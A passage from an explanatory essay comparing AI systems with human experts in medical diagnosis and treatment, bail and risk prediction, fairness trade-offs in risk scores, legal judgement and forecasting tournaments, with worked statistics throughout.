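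Memory probably explains much of the gap. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience could not use search engines or other online sources, because the cases were on the internet. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and got 19.9% right. The doctors in the Science version could use reference works and got 36.1% right. Other details may have changed between the versions, but being able to look things up very likely helped. No doctor can remember every specialty, and hospitals compensate for this by employing many doctors.

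The result therefore shows that MAI-DxO outperforms a lone generalist on hard written cases. That comparison is right for a rural clinic with no specialist within reach, but not for a teaching hospital. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, also complained that companies were making bold claims from research that had not been peer-reviewed. Publication in Science answers the objection about peer review, but not the one about specialists.

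None of the 304 difficult cases involved a healthy person or someone with a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system raises false alarms. False alarms could matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic with tiredness, and five of them have a rare disease. A system that recognises the disease in 80% of those who have it, but also suspects it in 5% of those who don't, would find four of the five and send about 50 other people for tests they don't need. The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they also came from patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

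The gatekeeper is also easier to question than most patients, because it answers in clinical language and reports each symptom accurately when asked. Part of a doctor's skill is getting a usable history from someone who is frightened or confused, and this test does not measure that.

### Emergency patients judged from their records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1 series of models on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced doctors read each patient's records as they stood at three moments, and each time listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. They usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or a machine, and they almost never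 guessed correctly. The table gives the number of patients for whom each list included the right diagnosis or a very close one.

| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 51 of 76 | 42 | 38 |
| First examination by an emergency doctor | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The model's lead over the better doctor shrank from nine patients to two as more information was added to the records, and at admission the differences were no longer statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that broad knowledge helps most when there are few clues and many diseases could explain them. Once the test results are in, both the model and the doctors have less room to improve.

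These patients were not textbook cases, and nobody had tidied their records for the experiment. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, regards that as its main finding. But he told KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The model and the doctors also worked from text alone, so the doctors could not see how ill a patient looked. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding which patients need treatment first and where to send them, and the experiment did not test those decisions.

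The other five experiments used written cases, most of them with o1-preview, an early version of the model. On 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was correct 52% of the time. In another experiment, graders scored how well the model and the doctors explained their reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and senior doctors on 28 of 80. But the model was not significantly better than the doctors or the older GPT-4 at listing the diseases that would be most dangerous to overlook. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues titled the study's 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the title of the Science version doesn't include the word "superhuman".

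A study from Mass General Brigham, another Boston hospital group, seems to contradict these results. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that researchers gave 21 language models 29 published cases in stages. Every model named the right disease more than 90% of the time when given all the facts, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses at the start of a case. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* names GPT-5 and Grok 4 as the best performers, so outdated models don't explain the failures.

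The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit for a list that contained the right answer. An appropriate list presumably also has to cover whatever else a doctor should rule out, which is harder. A list could include the patient's actual disease but omit a dangerous alternative, and the results on dangerous diseases suggest that the models have the least advantage in identifying those alternatives. The Mass General Brigham study compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show that doctors would have written better lists.

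### Choosing a treatment

Researchers can eventually check whether a diagnosis was correct, but they usually can't check whether a treatment plan was the best one, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on another treatment. They therefore ask experts what a good plan should contain and award points for each item.

Brodeur and colleagues used five such cases, which 25 experts had helped to develop and score. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for doctors using their usual resources. GPT-4 had scored 42%, so most of the models' lead over doctors appeared within a generation or two.

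A gap that wide deserves some suspicion, because practising doctors are unlikely to be getting two-thirds of their decisions wrong. A checklist rewards people for writing everything down, and a busy doctor may not write down a step he would take without thinking. An answer better than the experts' would also lose points, as in METR's open-ended tasks. With only five cases, a model's familiarity with one topic can shift the result considerably.

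A written case has no patient to consult about side effects, so whoever writes the checklist has to assume a treatment threshold or leave the question out.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real treatment decisions. In it, 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor. It also wrote a treatment plan, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Eight weeks later, three evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without knowing which were AMIE's.

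The evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Those qualities probably depend on knowing the patient and the clinic, such as whether someone can get time off for a scan or whether a cheaper test would do. AMIE may therefore have done worse on them as much because it lacked information as because its judgement was poorer. Libnanews' *AMIE* notes that the system had neither the full medical record nor a physical examination. The doctors also had an advantage in diagnosis, because they could read AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patient.

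The final diagnosis was somewhere on AMIE's list in 90% of cases, but it came first in only 56%. A long list can also do harm. One clinician thought AMIE's mention of lymphoma, a cancer, might have caused a patient unnecessary anxiety.

### Doctors working with AI

Hospitals today mostly use AI to advise doctors. If doctors and AI have different strengths, they should perform better together than either does alone. Two trials by Ethan Goh of Stanford and his colleagues tested this with GPT-4, and Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview. The table shows median scores.

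| Who decided | Diagnosis, six cases | Treatment, five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

In the diagnosis trial, doctors with access to a system that scored 92% by itself improved by only two points. In the treatment trial, doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone and somewhat better than doctors without it. Both trials used technology that is now outdated, and the diagnosis figures are so noisy that even o1-preview's lead over the unaided doctors fell just short of statistical significance. But the trials show that people don't necessarily follow good advice.

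The pattern extends beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. The combinations usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI improved the result when people were stronger, but adding a person made it worse when the AI was stronger. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which include medical diagnosis. The experiments predate today's models, and few participants had much practice working with AI, so training might improve the results.

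It is difficult for a doctor to improve on a strong AI system because it leaves her few errors to correct and many right answers to overrule by mistake. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor reviews every answer. If she corrects half of the 20 wrong answers, she gains 10 cases. If she also overrules 10% of the 80 right answers, she loses 8, and the total is 82. If she overrules 20% of the right answers instead, she loses 16 and the total falls to 74, which is lower than the 80 the system gets without her.

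If the system is right with probability a, the doctor improves on it only when the share of its errors that she corrects is more than a/(1 − a) times the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. That ratio is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. A doctor who improves on one year's model can therefore make the next model's results worse, even if her skill stays the same.

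This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A doctor who makes a few minor decisions worse but prevents a fatal one may do more good than harm, especially if the machine has blind spots like KataGo's. It might be best for doctors to overrule the machine only in certain kinds of cases, but someone would first have to find out which kinds.

### Whether doctors should stay in charge

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay arguing that doctors' involvement would eventually make care worse. Medical ethics researchers at the University of Pennsylvania wrote it with Neal Khosla, chief executive of Curai Health, and the investor Vinod Khosla. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, they claim that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, or doctors with AI, in the thinking parts of medicine. They expect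 the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose their skills. They predict that AI will be ready for real medical work of this kind in "maybe many" areas by 2030.

The evidence on teams gives the argument some support. There is also evidence that doctors lose skills when they work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After several months with the system, the rate was 22.4% among patients they examined without it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Unless the machine is always available and reliable, lost skill is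 a reason to make doctors keep practising without it rather than to remove them.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, takes the opposite view. In a framework published the same week as the essay, it insists that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The framework makes doctors responsible for keeping patients' trust, balancing competing risks, and making decisions that fit a patient's goals and circumstances, but does not try to preserve every task that doctors now perform. Another AMA statement, *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" and that patients need a doctor who understands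 their individual needs.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The essay is about who gets more decisions right, while much of the AMA's case is about whose aims a decision should serve and who is responsible when it goes wrong. A higher diagnostic score doesn't settle either of the AMA's questions. But the AMA's position also rests on the empirical assumption that doctors are better at finding out what patients want, and an AI system with unlimited time to ask might do this better than a busy doctor. In the AMIE study, doctors did modestly better on practicality, which supports the AMA's position as long as clinics give AI systems less information than they give doctors.

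Critics point out that the JAMA essay's writers profit from AI companies. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, agrees but replies that most writers in JAMA profit from whatever they recommend. The AMA has an obvious interest too. Prasad thinks it entirely possible that doctors will worsen results by overruling AI, and he doubts that comforting patients requires a specialist, since a nurse could do it. He also complains that both sides are arguing about the future, when a useful medical debate is about what a doctor should do tomorrow.

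### Do patients get healthier?

A better diagnosis improves a patient's health only if it leads to a different treatment, the patient receives that treatment, and it works. Many diagnoses make no difference to health. Doctors may give the same advice to rest for two different viral infections, and a patient with an untreatable disease may gain little from learning its name a week earlier. So a superintelligence could diagnose written cases much better than doctors do and still improve patients' health only slightly. Only trials that follow patients can measure that improvement.

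Some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with an AI system that scored each scan for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the system's marks to guide them. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by 44%.

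Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers found between screenings, which are often aggressive ones that the earlier screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether the AI group did no worse, and the result was enough to show that, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

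In MASAI, radiologists did far fewer readings and patients were apparently no worse off, which is encouraging for using a machine to take over part of a job. But the trial tested one narrow task with images, so it provides little evidence about a system that advises on any complaint a patient might bring.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model checking their notes for mistakes, and others did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When the clinics later asked patients how they were, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

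The result is compatible with the AI having a small benefit for patients' health or none. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, which leaves little room for improvement. If the true rates were 3.8% and 4.3%, a trial would have to follow up about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI helped to run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

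The AMIE study followed patients for eight weeks, but only to establish their final diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers flagged one hallucination, where the chatbot made something up, and five conversations in which the supervisor had to clarify a clinical point. Clinicians read the transcript before 44 of the 98 completed appointments. They said it helped them prepare for 33 of those appointments and might have changed their approach in 25. These answers measure whether clinicians found the transcripts useful. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients recovered any faster.

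So it is mostly unproven that outperforming doctors on cases leads to healthier patients. MASAI shows that AI can replace some of doctors' work without apparent harm, and the Nairobi study found fewer errors but no clear change in how patients felt. Neither tested an AI system that made the decisions alone, which the JAMA essay recommends for the future.

Microsoft now plans to test MAI-DxO on consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to Inc. Russia, the patients will receive standard care while the system makes its own recommendations, and researchers will compare these with the doctors' decisions. This is a sensible precaution with an untried system. But when the two disagree, the patient will get the doctor's treatment, so researchers will not see how the patient would have done under the system's recommendation.

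## Judges and prediction formulas in court

As with medical treatments, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different bail decision. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. Still, for more than 70 years researchers have compared how well experts and formulas predict human behaviour, and bail decisions have supplied some of their best data.

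### Simple formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of two ways to combine information about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) calls them clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, someone weighs the evidence informally, perhaps with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure to it, such as an equation. Meehl found that equations generally predicted better than people trained to make the same predictions.

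Later research has mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than those of experts. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well.

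A linear model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" model, a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that models with much cruder weights also beat experts. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies the paper discusses. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relationship.

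| Prediction | Average expert | Formula imitating the expert | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, by Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
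| Later ratings by professors, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the last study, the formula with equal weights put an applicant's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them. It predicted the professors' ratings much better than the committee had, although Dawes could compare the committee's predictions with those ratings for only 23 students. Equal weights can even predict better than fitted ones when there are few past cases, because the fitted weights then partly reflect chance patterns in the data.

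### Consistency rather than insight

The formulas that imitate experts are the best clue to why this happens. Researchers build one by finding the weights that best reproduce an expert's predictions. They don't use the students' or patients' actual outcomes to build it, yet it predicts those outcomes better than the expert does.

According to Dawes, the formula does better because it keeps the expert's general policy and removes her inconsistency. Suppose an expert's policy correlates 0.50 with the outcome, but half of the variance in her ratings comes from her mood or whichever case she saw last. Her ratings will correlate only 0.50 × √0.5, or about 0.35, with the outcome. The drop from 0.50 to 0.35 is close to the gap between the formulas and the Illinois students they imitated.

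The experts' weights added very little. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights, requiring only that each factor count in the right direction, and these did about as well as the experts' own. The experts' useful contribution was knowing which facts to look at and whether each was a good or a bad sign. In another study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula combining the recorded features did.

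The formulas are therefore better at combining information, which is part of a memory advantage, and a machine needs almost no intelligence to do this. They don't have better judgement in any broader sense, because people chose what to measure and what to predict.

These comparisons also gave both sides the same coded facts. Meehl himself said that if a formula predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, an expert who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts do worse than the formula when they see such exceptions too often.

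Defenders of the experts also complained that the formulas weren't much good. A dean told Dawes that the formula's correlation was only 0.4 and the committee's 0.2, and "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable. His question also applies to a superintelligence. If most of what happens to a 22-year-old depends on events after the prediction, even a superintelligence may do little better than the formula.

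People can predict reoffending more accurately when they get quick feedback. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which laypeople had predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as accurately as an algorithm. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely find out that quickly.

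### Bail decisions in New York

In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues published the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm. They used data on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, including about 758,000 cases in which a judge had decided whether to release the defendant before trial. The judges released roughly three-quarters of these defendants. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so Kleinberg and his colleagues trained their algorithm to predict that.

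The algorithm was more elaborate than Dawes's formulas. It combined many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the case, and each new tree corrected the earlier trees' errors. It used facts that judges also had at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. Kleinberg and colleagues trained it on some cases and tested it on others.

They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. If the city jailed as many people as before, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7%. If the rate of failures to appear stayed the same, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people.

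The judges' largest mistakes involved defendants who were obviously risky from their records. They released almost half of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those they released failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that imitated the judges' decisions, and like Dawes's imitations, it did better than the judges. The researchers concluded that whatever influenced judges besides the recorded facts, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, was mostly noise.

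### Unobserved outcomes

Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have appeared in court, so the simulation needs an assumption about them. It could treat them like released defendants with similar records. But a judge may have jailed a defendant for a reason the data do not record, such as a statement in the courtroom that he planned to leave the state. The algorithm would then release people who are riskier than their records suggest, and the simulation would overstate the algorithm's success.

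Kleinberg and colleagues tackled this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 out of 100 defendants, and a strict judge 80 out of a similar 100. The algorithm picks ten more defendants to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. The researchers then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

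This comparison requires no guess about what jailed defendants would have done. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges, which is good evidence that its advantage was real. However, the comparison only tests the choice of whom else to jail after a lenient judge has decided. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they are less certain.

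### Aims the algorithm did not predict

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but cared about something else. She might worry that he would lose his job in jail, or think that a missed court date matters much less than a violent crime. The algorithm would be better at reducing missed court dates, but possibly worse by her values.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether the gains worsened other outcomes judges might care about. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. These checks cover the most obvious alternative aims, but not aims the data don't record, such as keeping a particular family together.

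The economist Ashesh Rambachan used a different test that doesn't require listing the judges' aims. He asked whether their choices were consistent with accurate predictions and some stable set of priorities. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The others may make such mistakes too, but his estimate is a much weaker claim than saying an algorithm should replace every judge.

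### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A simulation also can't show what happens when a real judge receives a prediction. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested this. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses the defendant's age and eight other facts, most of them about his criminal history. It scores his risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a signature alone.

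The random assignment makes it possible to measure the score's effect on errors without knowing how many people in either group got bail needlessly. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't; with it, those numbers are 620 and 140. The judge mistakenly releases ten fewer people. Random groups contain about the same number of people who would behave well, so releasing 20 more of them means needlessly imposing bail on 20 fewer, and the total number of errors falls by 30.

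In the real trial, seeing the formula's recommendation didn't significantly improve judges' decisions. Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of the 943 cases where they didn't see it and in 24% of the 948 where they did, but their error rate was about the same. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, though there were some signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

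The score would have done worse than the judges if it had made the decisions alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate, because nobody knows what would have happened if judges who imposed bail had followed a recommendation to release instead. Even at the most favourable end of that range, the score would have made significantly more errors on violent crime than judges who decided without it. A large language model also did worse than the judges, although that test predates today's models. All these results come from interim data.

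This result doesn't necessarily contradict the New York study, because the two studies scored decisions differently. The Wisconsin error rate gives equal weight to a needless demand for bail and a crime by someone released, so by the threshold formula from medicine, bail is justified only when the risk is above 50%. Only about 5% of arrestees in the trial committed a new violent crime, so releasing nearly everyone would produce the fewest errors on violent crime. In cases where judges didn't see the score, they imposed cash bail 25% of the time, while the score recommended it 36% of the time.

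The score therefore did worse at least partly because its recommendations were harsh, which doesn't show that it ranked defendants by risk less accurately. The 2020 analysis also found that the score's recommendations may be too severe unless a county puts a very high priority on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of people in jail fixed. Their algorithm also used far more data than a nine-item checklist.

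The trial is still a useful check on the simulation, since a prediction does no good if a judge ignores it or follows it in the wrong cases. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Conflicting standards of fairness

A court that agrees on what to predict and how to weigh mistakes may also want the errors to fall equally on different groups. Some versions of this aim conflict with one another, and more intelligence does not remove the conflict.

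The dispute began with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the score was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. But among defendants who were not later arrested, it had labelled black defendants high-risk much more often than white defendants. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

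The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let the precision, V, be the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Let the miss rate, M, be the share of reoffenders not labelled high-risk, and let the false alarm rate, F, be the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

Out of everyone in the group, the score correctly labels a share p(1 − M). For every V correct labels there are 1 − V false ones, so the false alarms make up a share p(1 − M)(1 − V)/V of the group. Dividing by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

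F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

Suppose that 50% of people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 30% in another, and that the score has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
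| False alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

A person in Group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in Group B. This difference follows from the arithmetic, even though a label means the same thing in both groups and the score misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each.

Better prediction narrows the gap. With a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rates would be 5% and about 2%. But their ratio stays at 7 to 3 as long as precision and miss rates are equal across the groups, because everything else in the identity cancels out. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if the predictions are perfect and so produce no false alarms. A superintelligence could get close to perfection only if the facts available at the hearing almost determined what each defendant would later do.

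A court could equalise the false alarm rates by giving up one of the other equalities. For instance, if it kept the miss rate at 40% and raised Group B's false alarm rate to 40%, the score would wrongly label 160 more people in Group B without helping anyone in Group A. A better system could show the court every trade-off, but the court would still have to choose one.

One can also dispute the figures of 50% and 30%, because courts usually know about arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest members of Group A more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference reflects policing, and better predictions of arrest would reproduce that bias more accurately.

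### Language models as judges

Besides predicting what defendants will do, judges decide what the law requires, and language models can now attempt that too. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

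GPT-4o's decisions depended heavily on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, while the opposite was true of the judges' decisions. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. Law students given the same case had also followed precedent, so in this respect the model resembled people with legal training but no experience as judges.

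In 2026 Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more technical task, deciding which state's law applied to a car accident. It reached the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had done so in 52% of cases. Some versions of the case used a fixed rule to pick the state, and others used a looser standard that leaves more to the judge. The judges seemed to do somewhat better with the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

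One view is that GPT-5 was the better judge. Sympathy for a defendant is irrelevant to whether a lower court applied the law correctly, and people can't plan their lives around rules that courts follow half the time. Equal treatment also requires similar cases to end the same way whichever judge hears them. On this view, the experiments extend Dawes's results from prediction to law, since the machine was more consistent than the experts and outperformed them.

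The opposing view is that departing from a rule can be part of judging well. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who notices that a rule would produce an absurd or cruel result may be right to look for a way around it. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a tension between following rules and taking account of the circumstances of a case. Posner himself argued in a lecture in April 2026 that language models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

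A consistent model isn't necessarily neutral. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the claim that judges become more objective by using language models to interpret legal texts. Someone still has to choose the model and word the question, and a court that always uses the same model will repeat that model's mistakes in every similar case.

Which view is right about a particular judge depends partly on why she departs from the rule. If she would decide the same case differently next month, her departures are noise and nobody has a reason to prefer them. If she makes the same exceptions repeatedly and can explain them, she may be applying a value standard that the experiment counts as error. In the accident case, the judges were right 52% of the time on a question with two possible outcomes, which looks a lot like noise. But each judge decided the case only once, so the experiment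 can't rule out principled disagreement. The judges' sympathy in the war crimes case is harder to dismiss as noise, because it moved them in a consistent direction. A model's perfect score on the law doesn't settle whether judges have the authority to act on that sympathy.

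## Forecasting world events

Forecasting tournaments ask questions whose answers will become known, such as who will win an election, whether a central bank will cut interest rates, or how many cars Tesla will deliver by March. Entrants give probabilities, and the organisers score them when the answers come in. A decision to jail a defendant is harder to judge, because nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released.

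Superforecasters are the people who forecast most accurately over many questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on short-term questions, but no test has yet shown the AI systems to be clearly better.

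### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows how different forecasts of an event would score if the available evidence gives it a 70% chance.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
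|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. Forecasting exactly p reduces the second term to zero, but the first term stays the same however clever the forecaster is. If p is 70%, the first term is 0.21, and a flawless forecaster with the same evidence would have an expected score only 0.01 better than someone who says 60%.

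A difference that small is hard to detect. Over 50 such questions, the flawless forecaster would have about a 22% chance of scoring worse than the one who always says 60%. A test would need roughly 660 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

New evidence can improve forecasts much more than better reasoning can. Suppose research would split these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 45% chance. Someone who did the research would have an expected score of about 0.15, an improvement six times as large as the one the flawless forecaster made by reasoning perfectly from the old evidence. So even in a field where a machine could gain little by reasoning better about the news everyone reads, it could gain a lot by finding new evidence.

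### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar platforms. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events.

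In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, gets forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

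Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before, but the margin was small. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market price's on its market questions, and the superforecasters' score was 0.017 better on theirs. The difference of 0.005 is half the gap between the forecasters who say 70% and 60% in the table above.

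The humans and the AI systems answered different sets of questions. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in July 2024, when 39 of them each forecast once. Their score is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, while some AI systems have answered more than 3,000 market questions since. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by comparing each market forecast's error with the market's own error on that question. The institute acknowledges that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

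Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that even parity is too strong a claim. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that its forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers, but in 2024 they worked largely alone. It cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. It also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about teams is strong, because anyone paying for superforecasts would normally get a team's forecast.

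### Forecasting or copying the market

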